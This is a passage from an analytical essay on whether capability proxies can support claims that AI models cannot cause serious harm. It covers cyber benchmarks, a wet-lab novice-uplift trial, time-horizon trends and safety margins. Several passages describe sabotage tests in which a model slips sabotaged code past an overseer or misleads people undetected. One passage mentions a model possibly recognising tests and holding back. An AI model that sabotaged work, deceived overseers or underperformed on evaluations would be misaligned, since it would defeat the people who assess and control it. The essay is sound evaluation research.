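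The developer also needs to know that its list of routes is complete. Duvenaud (2024) describes a partial answer in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about sabotage tests developed with a team at Anthropic. The team tried to give the model as many openings as possible, for instance by using large bodies of code, so that the evaluators wouldn't have to decide in advance how it would attack. This helps cover methods the evaluators didn't foresee, but it doesn't test routes that the environment doesn't contain.

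### Rules that make a proxy harder than reality

Evaluators often add rules to score tests consistently and compare models. In CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 past software flaws, a model must crash a program using a particular flaw. The crash counts only if it doesn't also happen in the repaired version of the program. This rule confirms that the model used the assigned flaw, but a model that crashes the program through a different flaw gets no credit, even though an attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked.

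Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 74% on this benchmark. In Anthropic figures that Epoch AI cites, leading models succeed more than 95% of the time when any crash counts. Epoch AI also suspects that the instructions don't make clear which crashes count, so some models may be breaking a rule they don't know about.

ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws, requires the model to use the assigned flaw to run code of its choice on the target. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of the flaws make this possible. If the figure is 65%, a model that succeeds on 33% of the tasks has solved about half of the solvable ones. But the benchmark switches off standard security protections, which makes its tasks easier than most real attacks. Without further tests, it isn't clear which effect is larger.

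The choice of human participants can also make a task too hard or too easy. Duvenaud points out that misleading a person can be trivial if they trust the model and don't much care about the answer, and very difficult if they are an expert. If evaluators recruit sceptical experts, a model might fail the test even though it could easily deceive the people an attacker would choose.

A developer can often fix such a test by scoring it twice, once under the original rules and once counting as a success any result that would be good enough for an attacker. The stricter score is better for comparing models, but an argument that a model can't do the harmful task should use the more generous one.

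### Test scores and real flaws

In cybersecurity, evaluators can compare test scores with the flaws that people find in real software, whereas they cannot check a biological proxy against real attacks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

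Real discoveries rose at the same time. In April, when the model was released, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more high- and critical-severity flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May they disclosed 262% more than that baseline. According to Emberson, the June total was about 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

This is weaker evidence that the benchmarks predict real ability than it looks, for two reasons. First, spending also rose. Anthropic's programme for securing important software included up to $100 million in credits for its models, and more searching with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Second, most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it has been told about, while the disclosures measure how many flaws people found. Epoch AI found no benchmark for discovering flaws in source code that was still hard enough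 to separate the leading models.

A model can be good at finding security flaws but bad at exploiting them. Opus 4.6, for instance, found real security flaws in Firefox but almost never managed to turn such flaws into working attacks. A test of exploitation would have made the model look nearly harmless, even though an attacker able to write the exploits might have needed only its help finding flaws.

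The experience of the curl project, which maintains a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, gives some idea of what earlier AI scanners could do. The project had reportedly used several before it tried Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the new set-up was better at finding problems than the earlier ones. But the earlier scanners may have left little to find, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview was no better.

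Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploitation, and that its advantage in discovery probably comes more from raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws are serious. This is partly because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Exploitation helps with discovery but isn't necessary for it, so the two abilities could correlate strongly across models even if models don't always gain one before the other. A better comparison would give old and new models the same budget and the same unexamined code. It would still measure flaws found by defenders rather than successful attacks, which also depend on the target's defences and the attacker's aims.

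### The case for the ordering

Despite these exceptions, a model that is good at one difficult task is usually good at others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks that ranged from academic questions to paid professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis to look for a few underlying abilities that could explain these correlations. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks had in common.

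Other studies also found that this general ability explains much of the variation in models' scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work in which the figure was 65.6%.

An invented example shows how much it can help if the harmful task is harder than the proxy. Suppose ability at each task follows a bell curve across models, and the two abilities have a correlation of 0.75. If half of all models can do each task, 23% of the models that fail the proxy can do the harmful task. If half can do the proxy but only the top tenth can do the harmful task, the figure drops to about 0.7%. So when the harmful task is much harder than the proxy, failing a strongly correlated proxy can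 be nearly as reassuring as failing one that is necessary for the harmful task.

The developer would have to show that the gap in difficulty is large for models as well as for people. The correlation may also be lower among the models that matter most. A study that includes both old and new models will find a strong general factor partly because the newer ones are better at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points. Using several factors instead of one gave slightly better predictions of a model's score on an omitted benchmark, though with some prediction methods a single factor did better.

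Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds signs that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, a single factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The later group contained just four models, so this is weak evidence at most. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number predicts most scores well, but that which of two models scores higher can depend on the field. It cites an analysis that found a second pattern of strong coding but weaker vision and mathematics, which is common among Claude models.

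None of these studies could include the harmful tasks themselves, so applying their results to an attack is an extrapolation. This is most reasonable when the attack requires the same broad skills as the benchmarks, and least reasonable when it depends on something they don't measure, such as practical laboratory skill.

Serious attacks take many steps, which is the other reason to think the harmful task is harder than the proxy. Anthropic describes the processes behind biological and chemical weapons as prone to failure, often with many bottlenecks. If every step is required, the chance of finishing a project can't exceed the chance of completing its least likely step. For example, if an attacker with the model's help has a 5% chance of completing one required step, the chance of finishing the whole project is at most 5%, however easy the other steps are.

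The harmful task must be at least as hard as the proxy if the proxy is a step the attacker cannot avoid, or is no harder than such a step, because the whole task includes that step. Most biological proxies are safe substitutes for a step, so the developer still has to justify the claim that the substitute is no harder than the original.

### Testing the relation

Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how closely a proxy resembles its target. They describe each task with 18 numbers covering the thinking, fields of knowledge and resources it requires, and the nature of the risk. A formula turns the numbers for two tasks into a similarity score. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and learn how similar two tasks must be before results on one predict results on the other. Because nobody can measure uplift on the most harmful tasks, researchers would have to validate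 the method on safer tasks and then extend it to the harmful ones.

In a worked example, a biological proxy and its target have a similarity of 0.78. With assumed values for the other quantities, the chance that the proxy is valid comes to

1 / (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 × 0.78)) ≈ 0.88.

Vaccaro and colleagues say these values are only illustrative and that experts and experiments should determine the real ones. The real values would need to be quite different, because the illustrative ones give two tasks with a similarity of zero a 68% chance of counting as a valid pair.

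The standard for validity is also low. The detailed protocol recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, at which one result explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The main text gives a stricter example, in which the proxy explains more than 25% of the variation. If the abilities in the table of 100 models had a correlation of 0.25, with the same totals for each task, about 31% of the models that failed the proxy could do the harmful task, compared with 45% of all the models. A failure would be some evidence that a model couldn't do the harmful task, but a developer could hardly rely on it.

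A more basic difficulty is that the similarity score is symmetric, so it can't show whether the proxy or the target is harder, or whether one requires the other. The framework could help evaluators choose plausible proxies and avoid irrelevant ones. To establish which task is harder, they would also need to give many models pairs of safe tasks and count how often a model fails the supposedly easier task but passes the supposedly harder one. Even if 45 independent models failed the easier task and none of them passed the harder one, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence.

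Duvenaud's approach relies less on the harmful task being harder than the proxy, because the tests imitate the harmful behaviour itself. In one, a model tries to lead a person to a bad decision without arousing suspicion. In another, it tries to slip sabotaged code past an overseer. The team had found it couldn't defend thresholds that combined separate levels of skill in hacking, planning and manipulating people, so it gathered statistics on single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands that might occur in a year of use, and worked backwards to a threshold for each test.

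Suppose a model has 200,000 independent opportunities for sabotage in a year and tries every time. To keep the chance of even one success below 1%, its success rate per attempt would have to be under about 1 in 20 million. No practical test could establish a rate that low directly, so the argument has to include the chance that someone catches the model early and stops it, which is one reason to have an overseer in the tests.

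Duvenaud acknowledges that the tests are still "toy" in an important sense and don't settle where the thresholds should be. The team kept asking, "Are we even measuring the hard part of the skill?" In a large attack, the hard part might be waiting for the right moment or behaving consistently for months, which a test of one interaction can't measure.

Cybersecurity offers the best chance to check against real events whether a harmful task is harder than its proxy. AISI plans to test models on hardened and actively defended networks, and to track how well AI-assisted vulnerability searches and authorised test attacks work on real systems. If models that fail AISI's exercises regularly succeed at that work, the exercises are harder than the real tasks in some way that matters.

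## Proxies that test a skill other than the bottleneck

A proxy can mislead even if it is easier than the harmful task and a necessary part of it, because it may test a skill the attacker already has. In that case, the model's failure hardly matters.

Evaluators therefore have to identify the bottleneck separately for each kind of attacker. A biologist with years of laboratory experience may lack only a workable design, while a programmer may have no laboratory skills. A group with both a design and the skills may still lack materials, so even excellent advice on design and laboratory work would help it little.

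A proxy that tests a skill other than the bottleneck can give false reassurance when the model fails on a skill the attacker already has, or a false alarm when it passes on a skill that was never scarce.

### One project, two skills

Suppose a project needs both a sound design and competent laboratory work. If *D* and *W* are the chances of getting each right, and the two are independent, the project succeeds with probability *D* × *W*. A technician has *D* = 5% and *W* = 80%, and a theorist has *D* = 80% and *W* = 5%. Working alone, each would succeed 4% of the time.

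Now suppose they can use one of two AI models. Model X gets the design right 80% of the time but can't help in the laboratory. Model Y is useless at design but coaches beginners well enough to raise their *W* to 50%.

| Attacker | Alone | With model X | With model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician | 4% | 64% | 4% |
| Theorist | 4% | 4% | 40% |

Evaluators who rely on a written design test will see X pass and Y fail. These results correctly show which model helps the technician, but they are wrong for the theorist. X's pass is a false alarm because the theorist could already produce a design, and Y's failure is falsely reassuring because Y makes the theorist ten times as likely to succeed. A test of laboratory coaching would correctly identify the model that helps the theorist but not the one that helps the technician.

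When *D* rises, the chance of success rises by the increase in *D* multiplied by *W*. A ten-percentage-point increase in *D* raises the technician's chance of success by eight points but the theorist's by only half a point.

A novice who needs two skills and has a 5% chance at each would succeed 0.25% of the time. Model X alone raises the success rate to 4%, which is 16 times as high but still low, and model Y alone raises it to 2.5%. With both models, the novice succeeds 40% of the time. A developer that tests only its own model could miss this combined effect, because novices may be able to get the help its model lacks elsewhere.

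### The wet-lab trial

In biology, people often assume that the novice's bottleneck is tacit skill, practical know-how that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera says it includes muscle memory and sense memory, which people learn through hands-on mentorship. Two examples are keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Written questions can't measure either skill, so if tacit skill is what novices lack, a model's high score on a written test may be a false alarm.

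*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

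The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

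The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Of these differences, only the one among regular attenders was statistically significant, and it is modest evidence because it was one of several secondary comparisons. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, a significant difference across all participants. Its success rates were higher on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was significant across all participants. Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of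 the other group completed each of 21 steps.

The main result is very uncertain because so few people finished. Active Site, which ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could change it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead, at 7.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models greatly lowering the success rate or greatly raising it.

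Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. After seeing the results, they chose a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They used it to estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect on the average novice, but it doesn't show that AI was no help.

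### What the trial implies about written tests

Participants in the laboratory study could use o3, which had outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols in writing. In the study of computer-based tasks by Zhang and colleagues, access to models roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly. In the laboratory, the odds of completing the core tasks were slightly lower with AI than without it. The two studies had different participants and tasks, but an evaluator who had seen only the written results would have expected AI to help much more in the laboratory than it did.

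Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. Participants also may not have used the models as well as they could have. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that novices lacked tacit skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it. During the trial, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the group without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

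But the trial also cast doubt on experts' ideas about which skills are scarce. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. A model that could teach this skill would have alarmed an evaluator who treated it as the main barrier, even though most novices could learn it from ordinary websites and videos.

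The trial left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA task, which made it easier than a real attack. It also imposed restrictions that an attacker wouldn't face, including the ban on studying between sessions, which made it harder. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

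*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of the trial by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute. The researchers reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. In this task, participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use and how to join them, then assemble them by hand.

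In the AI group, 60 people requested materials for this task. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. By those figures, almost four in five people with a good plan failed at the lab work, so hands-on skill looked like the main bottleneck.

The notebooks, however, showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that needed no laboratory skill.

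These figures fit the two-skill example. Of the 60 people, 29 (48%) had a correct plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded at the bench, for an overall success rate of 20%. If a better model had given all 60 people a correct plan, and 41% had still succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have finished instead of 12.

This is probably an optimistic estimate. People who arrived at the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. Someone who failed at the bench with the right pieces might also have switched to the wrong ones, in which case the analysis would wrongly attribute a practical failure to the plan. Even so, low success in a laboratory doesn't by itself show that tacit skill was the bottleneck. Evaluators need to check whether people were following good instructions.

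### From mid-2025 to late 2026

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect. But if the 41% figure is roughly right, most novices would still fail the DNA task at the bench, even with perfect planning advice.

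Higher scores on written tests are weak evidence that the benefit of models in the laboratory has grown. Models were already beating experts on written tests in 2025, when the trial found no significant effect on how many people completed the core tasks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. This was about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's score, but the newer model did worse than its predecessor on questions about molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge.

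Automating lab work could change the bottleneck more than better answers do. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to carry out a routine, harmless DNA assembly. The assembly worked in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the product. The model made some programming errors but consistently corrected them after seeing the error messages. Using such a robot would reduce the manual skill an attacker needs, but the attacker would have to get access to one and supply it with the right materials.

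Three successes are a small sample. By the same reasoning as for a run of failures, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, at 95% confidence. The comparison with the simulated version of the test is still useful, because the model did worse there. The researchers suspect this was because it didn't always check its work with the software provided. A developer who had seen only the simulated failures would have underestimated what the model could do with a real robot.

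In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers gives further reasons not to generalise too far from the result. The trial covered a single threat model, in which a novice tries to do laboratory work, and provides much less evidence about teams of experts working on new designs. Real users might also have months to learn how to use a model, or benefit from tools that others build on it. Still, the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters consulted, and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk.

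The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models appeared while it was running. A developer who relies on it in late 2026 needs separate evidence that its own model helps novices no more than the 2025 models did. Without a new trial, the old one is a useful baseline for what novices can do unaided, but a poor upper bound on what they can do with a current model.

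### Proxies for scarcer skills

Once models beat experts on questions about known facts and procedures, evaluators can learn more by testing something models still find difficult. One candidate is deciding what experiment to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. The model sees the records available at the time and has to commit to a next step. The researchers compare its answer with the laboratory's actual decision, using 20 to 22 criteria for each task.

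GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the knowledge they needed. A low score is therefore most reassuring about novices, because an experienced scientist might supply the hint without thinking about it. Such a scientist might also find some of the choices marked wrong reasonable, since the laboratory's decision was not necessarily the only good one.

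Interpreting messy results is another everyday skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because tests based on charts and images from published papers may leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that people encounter in a laboratory. A model could do well on published figures and still be little help to someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

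OpenAI used several more unusual proxies for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of them. In one of them, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet made public, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. Someone who could predict results well would waste less time on failed experiments.

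Twenty-one results are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If a model judged 14 of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 43% to 85%, so the model might only be guessing. A user also needs to know which predictions to trust. *SciPredict*, a public test of the same kind of skill, found that leading models predict experimental outcomes about as accurately as human experts but are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a bad guide to how often they are right. Neither test measures whether anyone could carry out the experiment.

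EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI measures each method's accuracy on results the model hasn't seen and grades its novelty separately. It treats accuracy and novelty together as a proxy for the creativity that might open up threats nobody has anticipated. But a computer can check these predictions quickly, whereas an idea for a physical experiment may take weeks to test. A model could pass by improving its method through rapid trial and error but still struggle where each trial is slow.

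In a third test, by Sequitur Research, the model ran a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. It had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms without further guidance, which meant designing the experiment, operating instruments, handling samples, recovering from mistakes and interpreting the data. This covers much more of a project than a written question does, but it leaves out anything the simulation doesn't reproduce. The test also assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility, and access to one could be the bottleneck for an attacker.

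OpenAI has not yet decided what score on the laboratory simulation would indicate concerning uplift, so a low score can't yet support an inability argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations for its High and Critical levels of biological capability from "additional informational assessments". OpenAI rated the model High. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical level. Mowshowitz doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't confident, partly because the model may have recognised the tests and held back.

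### What was measured, and what claim does it support?

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, a post written with CSET, Batalis (2026) proposes that readers treat AI evaluations like any other scientific experiment and ask what the researchers measured and what claims the result supports. Batalis stresses that a well-designed test can still fail to support a broader claim based on it.

In one of Batalis's example tests, a model looks for errors that someone has added to a published laboratory protocol. One set of questions in *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark for biology research, is similar. Experts change a detail, such as a temperature, so that the procedure will clearly fail, and the model must identify the error that explains the result. In a real failed experiment, the written protocol may be correct and the fault may lie in the materials or in someone's technique. There may also be several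 faults, or the user may have described the problem badly. A model that passes has shown that it can find a planted error, which is only part of helping a person recover from a failure.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) measures how well models plan DNA work, and its limitations section states that it doesn't measure whether they improve results in the lab. It also gives the model only one reply, so a developer would need other evidence to conclude from a failure that the model couldn't help a scientist who works with it for a week.

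The same questions apply to a failure that OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a version without safeguards to look for ideas for biological threats. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge early in a search. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

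OpenAI measured what two experts could get from the model with deliberately simple prompts. That supports a claim about attackers who depend on the model for an idea. The model's failure to produce original ideas would not hinder an attacker who wants to copy a known threat, or a specialist who has their own ideas and needs help only with the laboratory work.

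## Safety margins and other ways to repair the argument

A developer can allow for these errors by claiming inability only when a model falls far short of the dangerous level. The safety margin is the gap between what the model has been shown to do and that level. Other repairs are meant to make the errors smaller or catch them sooner. None of them fixes all four steps of the argument, and most take time or money or prevent a developer from releasing a harmless model.

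### Easier versions of the task

Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin by testing a model on parts of the harmful task and on easier versions of it. If a model can manage only a simple version of a cyberattack, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and a real, unaided attack. A single pass-or-fail proxy can't measure this margin, because a model that nearly passes gets the same result as one that fails completely.

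Easier versions of the task also help check the test itself. If a model passes three versions and fails the fourth, the prompts, software and marking worked for at least the first three.

A wide margin can compensate for moderate errors in sampling, elicitation and attacker equivalence. It helps less with errors in the difficulty ordering, since the task versions may not get harder for models in the same order as they do for people. Evaluators can check the order among the versions that are safe to run, but not whether the real attack is harder than all of them.

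The margin also needs a unit. A rise from 10% to 20% on a benchmark could be a trivial improvement or a huge one. One alternative is task length, the time a skilled person would need to complete the task.

### Thresholds below the dangerous level

METR used task length in an example protocol in 2024, for the threat of models acting without human direction. It sorted tasks into seven levels, from a few minutes to as much as 256 hours, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one below. Evaluators average the model's success rate within each level and add the averages to get *L*. They then convert *L* to a horizon in hours:

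*H* = 4^*L* / 60.

A model that always succeeds at the lowest level, and succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the next four, has an *L* of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR judged that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm, even if its developer scaled up the training fourfold. The developer would also raise the model's score to allow for later elicitation or further training before comparing it with a threshold.

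Like a margin, a deliberately low threshold leaves room for error, and the developer commits to it before seeing the results. It will also stop some harmless models. METR expected that when a model crossed the threshold, the developer should often pause and build better tests before paying for protections that might not be needed. It also recognized that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the answer it wanted.

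The EU's code of practice is meant to limit that freedom. Companies still choose their own risk tiers, but according to CSET, they must make the tiers measurable and define them in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release.

Low thresholds also go out of date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, at about two hours on a later and somewhat different measure. A developer relying on the one-hour threshold could have used it for about a year.

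### Tests that trail behind the models

Low thresholds are useful partly because testing tends to lag behind capability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this lag. They place danger on a single scale and take the evaluators' estimate to be the highest level that any test detects. The tests never exaggerate in this model, so the estimate is always a lower bound. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate *k* per unit of the scale, the chance that they have not yet detected the crossing of a threshold *y*\* when the model's true level is *y* is

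e^(−*k*(*y* − *y*\*)).

In the long run, the estimate trails the truth by an average of 1/*k*.

In one illustration from Bova and colleagues, the danger scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one unit per period. When evaluators detect the crossing, they do so after an average of 1.5 periods with weak tests, and half a period with tests that detect danger at four times the rate. If evaluators have built few tests for levels above 6, the weak tests miss the crossing altogether 40% of the time, up from just under 10%. If the threshold itself lies where tests are scarce, even the better tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

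Suppose a model becomes dangerous at level 5 and *k* is 0.5. An alarm set at 5 cannot go off until the model is already dangerous. By the same formula, an alarm set at 3 has a 63% chance of going off by the time the model reaches level 5, or 98% if *k* is 2. This benefit depends on having sensitive tests just above the alarm's threshold, so a developer gains little by lowering the threshold without adding tests there.

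These numbers are only illustrative, and a single scale of danger assumes an orderly ranking, which models' uneven skills call into question. Bova and colleagues also say that developers working to a deadline may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and put their effort into justifying the dismissal, which better tests wouldn't fix.

### How many months a margin lasts

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest trend. The length of the largely software tasks that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the dangerous level is *M* times the measured one, and the evaluators' elicitation missed a factor of *E*, the time left is

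*t* = 3.6 × log₂(*M*/*E*) months.

An eightfold margin is three doublings, so it lasts about 11 months if the trend holds. If elicitation missed a factor of two, well within the range of gaps evaluators have found, the real margin is fourfold and lasts about 7 months. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models began in June 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026, so a 7-month margin could run out before a developer had results from a similar trial.

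The trend compares successive models, so the 11 months is an estimate of when a new model might reach the dangerous level. A trained model's capabilities change only as people find better ways to use or modify it.

The result depends on which models define the trend. The first three rows of the table use METR's estimates from January 2026.

| Trend | Doubling time | Life of an eightfold margin | If elicitation missed a factor of two |
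|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 19 months | 13 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months | 9 months |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months | 6 months |
| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 11 months | 7 months |

The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, it was 165 days with METR's previous set and 131 days with the newer one.

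The starting point is even more uncertain. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about 5.3 hours half the time, but the confidence interval extended to 12 hours. A threshold set at eight times the estimate would be only 3.5 times the top of the interval, and at the November rate, models would close that gap in about six and a half months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true figure were 66 hours, models would reach a threshold of eight times the estimate in two months at the same rate.

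The intervals are this wide because few tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of treating the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress on the trend.

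Forecasts based on the trend have been hard to judge even after the fact. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 estimate, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. The forecast may therefore have been quite good, although scores on different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable.

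Progress could also speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR report estimating that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. The 3.6-month figure may already include some of this acceleration. If the pace doubled again, an eightfold margin would last a little over five months.

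An eightfold margin in task length can also correspond to different gaps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer whose model has a time horizon near the low end of the 2-to-30-minute range has a smaller safety margin than the ratio suggests.

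### Why software may be a poor guide to other dangers

METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks whose answers a program can check. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks because they can reward every correct answer automatically. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify.

METR's results support that caution. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models had improved at designing evaluations over the past year, though, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

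Real work also seems to be harder than the benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no tested model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, even though two of them led Epoch's benchmark index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that benchmark-based estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. The exact ratios deserve little weight because Naam extrapolated the benchmark estimates from an index of general capability, but a similar gap would mean that a margin measured on software benchmarks lasts longer in practice.

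A developer can't count on that for other dangers. In biology, people spend much of their time waiting for cells to grow or learning to handle them, and neither kind of time measures how hard the work is for a model. Progress there could be slower than in software for years and then jump if laboratory robots removed the need for manual skill. Misleading someone may take one sentence or several months, so the task has no natural length.

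Existing trend data fit cybersecurity best. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, an eightfold margin would last about 14 months, but newer models have exceeded that trend. For any other danger, a developer would need to measure how several generations of models have done on proxies for that danger. Until it has done so, it has no good way to estimate how long its margin will last.

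### Stand-ins for the attacker

A safety margin allows for attackers who get more out of a model than the evaluators did. Evaluators can also try to match those attackers by using what Redwood Research calls a "bounding adversary", a stand-in at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. If the stand-in fails the proxy, the real attacker should fail it too, which would justify the elicitation and attacker equivalence steps.

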